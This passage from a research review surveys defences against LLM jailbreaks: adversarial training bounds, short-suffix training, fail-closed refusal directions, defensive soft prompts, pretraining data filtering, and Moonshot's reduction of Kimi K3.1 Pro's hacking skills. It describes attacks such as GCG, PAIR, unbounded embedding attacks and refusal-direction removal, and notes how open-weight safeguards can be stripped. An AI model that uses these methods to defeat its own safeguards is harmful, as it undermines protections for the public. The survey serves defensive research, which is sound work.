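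The same formula shows that, for a fixed embedding matrix, a very large $\varepsilon$ shrinks the prediction to nearly zero regardless of the examples. The model is then hard to manipulate but also useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything.

This makes the transfer from vectors to text plausible but doesn't prove it for real language models, because the result is an upper limit on error in a linear model, and refusal is neither linear nor a regression problem. Fu and Wang tested one prediction by adding a penalty that makes the singular values of a real model's embedding matrix more equal. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded 41% of the time against the original model, 23.6% after CAT and 15.6% with the penalty. On Vicuna, the penalty left the model slightly less robust than CAT did but preserved much more of its quality. Its replies beat a reference model's in 65% of comparisons, against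 37% for CAT and 77% for the original.

The penalty may not have caused the better quality on Vicuna. The version with the penalty also lowered the weight on the adversarial loss from CAT's 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself explain the improvement. Making the penalty five times stronger also changed the results surprisingly little. Running CAT with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty would separate the effects of the two changes.

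### Short suffixes and long attacks

A related analysis covers training on text. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied a similar linear model and found that the part of the error limit that depends on suffix length grows as

$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}=\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4$$

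where $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the lengths of the suffixes in training and in the attack. If the attacker's suffix becomes six times longer, the defender only has to train on suffixes $\sqrt6\approx2.4$ times longer to keep this term the same.

They then trained five real models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks had a correlation above 0.7 with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on every model. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks of every tested length by at least 30%. This training took about 14 hours on Vicuna, compared with 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

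The square-root relationship was less reliable for suffix attacks other than the one used in training. On Llama 3 it disappeared for all four, although two of these almost never succeeded, which left little variation to explain. Training also helped against PAIR, which adds no suffix, but training on longer suffixes didn't help more. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% with 50-token suffixes. The experiments provide no direct evidence about soft tokens.

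### Training several refusal features

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the finding that removing one refusal direction is often enough to stop a model from refusing. Their remedy is to make the model learn backups. In each of ten rounds, they search for a direction that controls refusal, remove it along with all the directions found earlier, and train the model to refuse without them. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the removal changes each activation $a$ to

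$$a'=a-QQ^{\top}a$$

A second loss keeps the model's probabilities on harmless requests close to the original ones, with nothing removed.

After this training, removing all ten directions from Llama 3 raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. The rate rose to 97% in a comparison version where each training round had removed only the newest direction, so the model could keep relying on the older ones. This is good causal evidence that the method creates backups, though the test is close to the training condition. There are probably fewer than ten distinct features of this kind, since the last five directions were barely active on any prompt. None of the six text attacks suppressed all of the first five directions.

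The table shows the Llama 2 results on 200 harmful requests and 50 from XSTest.

| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | GCG | PAIR | Average of six attacks | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0% | 11.0% | 14.2% | 72% |
| CAT | 19.5% | 31.0% | 8.8% | 20% |
| Latent adversarial training | 1.0% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Fail-closed training | 1.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 46% |

Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time after fail-closed training, compared with 2.1% after latent training and 4.5% after CAT. The difference between fail-closed and latent training was not quite statistically significant. Fail-closed training's advantage on XSTest is partly due to its training data, which included 200 other XSTest requests.

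PAIR's success rate rose from 11% to 31% after CAT, which is too large an increase to be chance variation among 200 requests. But this doesn't show that CAT generally makes models more vulnerable to rewriting, because PAIR's success rate fell on the other four models in the same study. Fu and Wang trained their own CAT version of Llama 2 and saw a fall from 24.2% to 13.4%, and Xhonneux and colleagues measured 0% both before and after CAT.

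PAIR results also vary a lot between studies of the same model. For the published R2D2 model, Xhonneux and colleagues report 40% in their text and 60% in their table, while *MixAT* reports 7.5%. The finding that CAT usually protects less well against PAIR than against GCG is more dependable. PAIR changes the words of a request and their positions, so the result has little in common with the slightly shifted embeddings of the original request that CAT trains on.

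### Outside the bound

None of this says much about unrestricted soft prompts. Let $G(\delta)$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a harmful reply when the request's vectors change by $\delta$. Suppose training has achieved $G\ge m$ for every change up to size $\varepsilon$, with $m>0$, and $G$ falls by at most $K$ for each further unit of distance. The refusal is then certain to stay the likelier reply only up to a distance of

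$$\varepsilon+\frac{m}{K}$$

Beyond that, anything could happen. Even inside the bound there is no guarantee, because ten gradient steps may miss the worst change.

Actual embedding attacks use much larger perturbations. On three models, Dubey and colleagues added noise over 40 times as large as a 5% bound would allow. Soft tokens added after the request have no original embedding to stay close to, and the usual attack doesn't limit their values.

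Xhonneux and colleagues tested their own models with and without a bound on the embedding perturbations. The adversarially trained models resisted bounded attacks better than the originals did. When the bound was removed, the attack's loss fell to zero on every model, below the level at which all the harmful requests received an affirmative response. They present the unbounded attack as a check that training hadn't merely made the gradients useless to an attacker. The result doesn't show that the replies went on to give correct harmful content.

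Training with a much larger bound wouldn't solve the problem. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds the largest distance between any two embeddings, the region around a harmful request contains every text of the same length, including harmless questions, and the toward loss teaches the model to refuse those too. A defender who wants a helpful model therefore has to leave most of the embedding space out of training, and anyone who can write vectors into an open-weight model can search that space for an attack.

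## Defensive soft prompts and the removal of dangerous training data

Adversarial training is meant to make refusal harder to break. Two other defences do not change the refusal training. One adds learned vectors to the input that make safe answers more likely, using the same kind of optimisation as the attacks to find them. The other keeps dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal if an attack defeats refusal.

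### A safe prompt and its opposite

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, optimise two soft prompts for each model, a procedure they call Opposite Prompt Optimization. The safeguarding prompt $z$ starts as the embeddings of a written safety instruction. Let $r$ be a refusal of a harmful request $x$, $h$ a harmful reply to it, and $y'$ a normal reply to a harmless request $x'$. With averages over examples and tokens, the loss is

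$$L(z)=-\mathbb E\log p(r_t\mid[z;x],r_{<t})-\mathbb E\log\!\big(1-p(h_t\mid[z;x],h_{<t})\big)-\mathbb E\log p(y'_t\mid[z;x'],y'_{<t})$$

The first term rewards refusing, the second penalises each token of the harmful reply, and the third discourages refusing harmless requests. The second term can't fall below zero, whereas the away loss in continuous adversarial training can decrease without limit. The adversarial prompt is trained with the same loss but with $r$ and $h$ swapped, which makes it a universal embedding attack. Training either prompt takes only 200 instructions with three replies each, and a few minutes on a GPU.

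When the model writes a reply, it runs once with each prompt and combines the two sets of token scores:

$$\text{score}=\text{score}_{\text{safe}}-\alpha\,\text{score}_{\text{adv}}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p\propto\frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{adv}}^{\,\alpha}}$$

Suppose the safeguarding prompt makes "Sorry" 1.5 times as likely as "Sure", while the adversarial prompt makes it nine times less likely. With $\alpha=0.5$, the odds of "Sorry" over "Sure" rise to $1.5\times\sqrt9=4.5$. The method roughly doubles the computation for every token.

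Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmless replies rose from 71.4% with a written safety prompt to 92.4% with learned vectors. Contrasting the written prompt with no prompt reached 85.4%, so two-thirds of the gain didn't need learned vectors. The largest improvement, from 50.4% to 92.2%, was on a version of Llama 2 that its developers had fine-tuned without safety examples. Evidently a few vectors can bring out refusal even in a model with little refusal training, as well as suppress it in models with extensive refusal training.

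The results provide little evidence about aligned models under attack, because the test requests had no attack added. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 already gave harmless replies to 98–100% of these requests, and the defence could only raise that to 100%. General quality held up on two of the three models tested. On the third, a small Guanaco, the win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85% on a sample of 100 instructions.

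### A vector computed for each request

A fixed soft prompt has to suit every request. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, generate a different vector each time and insert it deep inside the model:

1. In advance, they compare activations at the last token of harmful and harmless requests, and choose the layer where the two groups are least similar. On five models this was 62–81% of the way through.
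2. The model processes a new request up to that layer, with an empty slot after the last token that the earlier layers ignore.
3. A small two-layer network reads the last token's activation and outputs one vector.
4. The vector fills the slot, and the remaining layers use it while writing the whole reply.

Only the small network learns. If $a(x)$ is the activation it reads and $g_w$ is the network with parameters $w$, training minimises

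$$\lambda_h\,\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,g_w(a(x)))\big]+\lambda_b\,\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x',g_w(a(x')))\big]$$

where $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_b$ set the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The training attacks were 50 examples of GCG and human-written jailbreaks. The table gives average success rates over nine conditions, including GCG, PAIR and plain requests, and the share of borderline harmless requests that each model answered.

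| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, fixed vector | Attacks, generated vector | Harmless answered, no defence | Harmless answered, generated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.8% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 94.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 59.5% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 91.5% | 94.6% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 35.4% | 47.2% | 0.7% | 90.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 9.6% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 69.4% | 93.2% |
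| OpenChat, 7 billion | 71.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% | 96.5% | 95.6% |

The fixed vector, trained on the same data and inserted at the same layer, was mostly ineffective, so the benefit comes from adapting the vector to the request. The small differences from the undefended models may not be real, because several of the undefended rates are impossible with the stated 230 prompts per attack and apparently come from another sample. MMLU scores fell by at most two points.

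The network seems to classify each request as harmful or harmless, then generate a vector that pushes the model towards refusing or answering. That would explain why Llama 2 became both safer and less prone to refuse harmless requests. An attacker could try to break the defence by looking for text whose activation at the chosen layer looks harmless. If that worked, the vector might even encourage the model to comply. Obidov and colleagues report no attack designed around the defence, and all nine conditions used text, so there is no evidence on soft tokens or noise.

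### Who controls the input

Both defences assume that someone other than the attacker runs the model. Obidov and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters but can't change them, as when a company hosts a public model. The attacker can download the same model, search for a jailbreak and paste it into the company's service, but can't remove the vectors that the company adds there.

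Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine can leave out a defensive soft prompt. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* about all safeguards outside a model's parameters, which they call trivial to disable. An attacker who can mount an embedding attack can usually also remove the defensive prompt. Defensive soft prompts are therefore a reasonable layer of defense against text attacks on a hosted service, but they offer almost no protection against attacks that use soft tokens directly.

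### Training without the dangerous text

Removing dangerous text before training is a defense that doesn't depend on who runs the model. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge after training, but much of that knowledge tends to come back under attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to test whether dangerous knowledge is harder to elicit from a model that never learned it.

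Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The filters targeted biology as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. A keyword list flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms, which made up about 8% of the general text. The strong filter removed every flagged document in both stages. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it restored flagged documents that a small classifier classified as safe. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

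None of these models had chat training, so presumably none had learned to refuse. This makes the experiment unusually useful for separating ability from refusal, because a wrong answer can't be a hidden refusal.

On the standard four-option test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two other versions. One leaves out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the filtered models scored above chance on it but below the unfiltered model. The other scores each option separately, so the model never has to choose between letters, and the filtered models scored at chance on it. The researchers found no drop in the filtered models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

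### Attacks on the filtered models

The attack most like a soft prompt changed the activations at the prompt's tokens at five depths, starting from layer 0. The researchers optimised one set of changes on 32 questions and tested it on others. The attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice version of the test but failed on the version that scores each option separately. The researchers suspect it taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions.

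If so, the result adds to the doubt about the multiple-choice accuracy that Che and colleagues restored to unlearned models, because here an attack raised the scores of models trained without the material. These models aren't a perfect control, since the filter will have missed some relevant text.

In a harder test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the filtered models still resisted the attack. Casper and colleagues estimate that defences added after training last at most several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit breakers, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

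This contrast is the study's best evidence. A model that recovers an answer after a few steps of unrelated training must already have had the knowledge, while one that still answers poorly after thousands of steps on relevant textbooks is probably learning the subject for the first time.

The barrier is low in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be getting good data, since the research dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has established how much data a real attacker would need. The models were small and not especially capable. Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need much stricter filtering.

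The team also tried adding false information about the filtered topics to the training data. It didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly by making them more familiar with biology questions.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained without dangerous facts can still use them if the user supplies them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped this, because they disrupt the model's processing of the topic as well as its recall. But fine-tuning combined with the abstract defeated every defence they tested.

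This weakness may matter less than it seems for human attackers, because someone who already has the right paper gains little from a model that repeats it. The concern is greater for a model that can search the web and combine sources by itself. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own subject better than novices do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a subject might search it badly, but they know of no direct test of this on large models. On a hosted service, the weakness could be useful, because a provider could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

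Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour, perhaps because insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare information. If this is right, filtering can't replace refusal training, though it can limit the dangerous information a model can provide once refusal fails. Filtering scientific content can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and explain that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why.

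### Kimi K3.1 Pro and skills that a model can rebuild

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found hacking material in the data for its later training stages and in its reinforcement-learning tasks, and removed it while keeping general programming material.

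The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removal. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

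Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard the removal may have worked. A table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights, lists DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 85.7% on the same test, which the unfiltered Kimi would have beaten but the released one doesn't. On ExploitBench, a public test built from flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, far behind GPT-6 Astra's 100. But Kimi K3 had scored only 32.2% on it in a British and American government evaluation in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evaluators also found that Kimi K3 helped with exploits without objecting, so an attacker wouldn't have needed soft tokens.

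The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is indirect. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original training. Filtering only the later training stages withholds further practice but can't produce a model that never learned about hacking.

Filtering training data may also work poorly against hacking, even when a model is trained from scratch. Much of hacking is reading code closely, guessing where it breaks, and running programs to check, and a model practises all of these when it learns to fix bugs. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem. An unusual fact about a virus, by contrast, is hard to work out from general biology.

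Feedback probably makes the difference larger. Suppose a laboratory procedure depends on ten obscure facts, and a filtered model guesses each correctly half the time. It gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, and the user can't tell from the output which attempt is correct. Suppose instead that a model has a 5% chance of exploiting a software flaw on each independent try. It has a $1-0.95^{50}\approx92\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, and the user can see from the program's behaviour which try worked. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small remaining ability can be much more useful for hacking than for biology.

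Moonshot's two scores don't show how quickly fine-tuning on hacking material would close the 9.5-point gap. The weights have been public since early November, so anyone with enough hardware can try this fine-tuning. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent also reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, while Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private.
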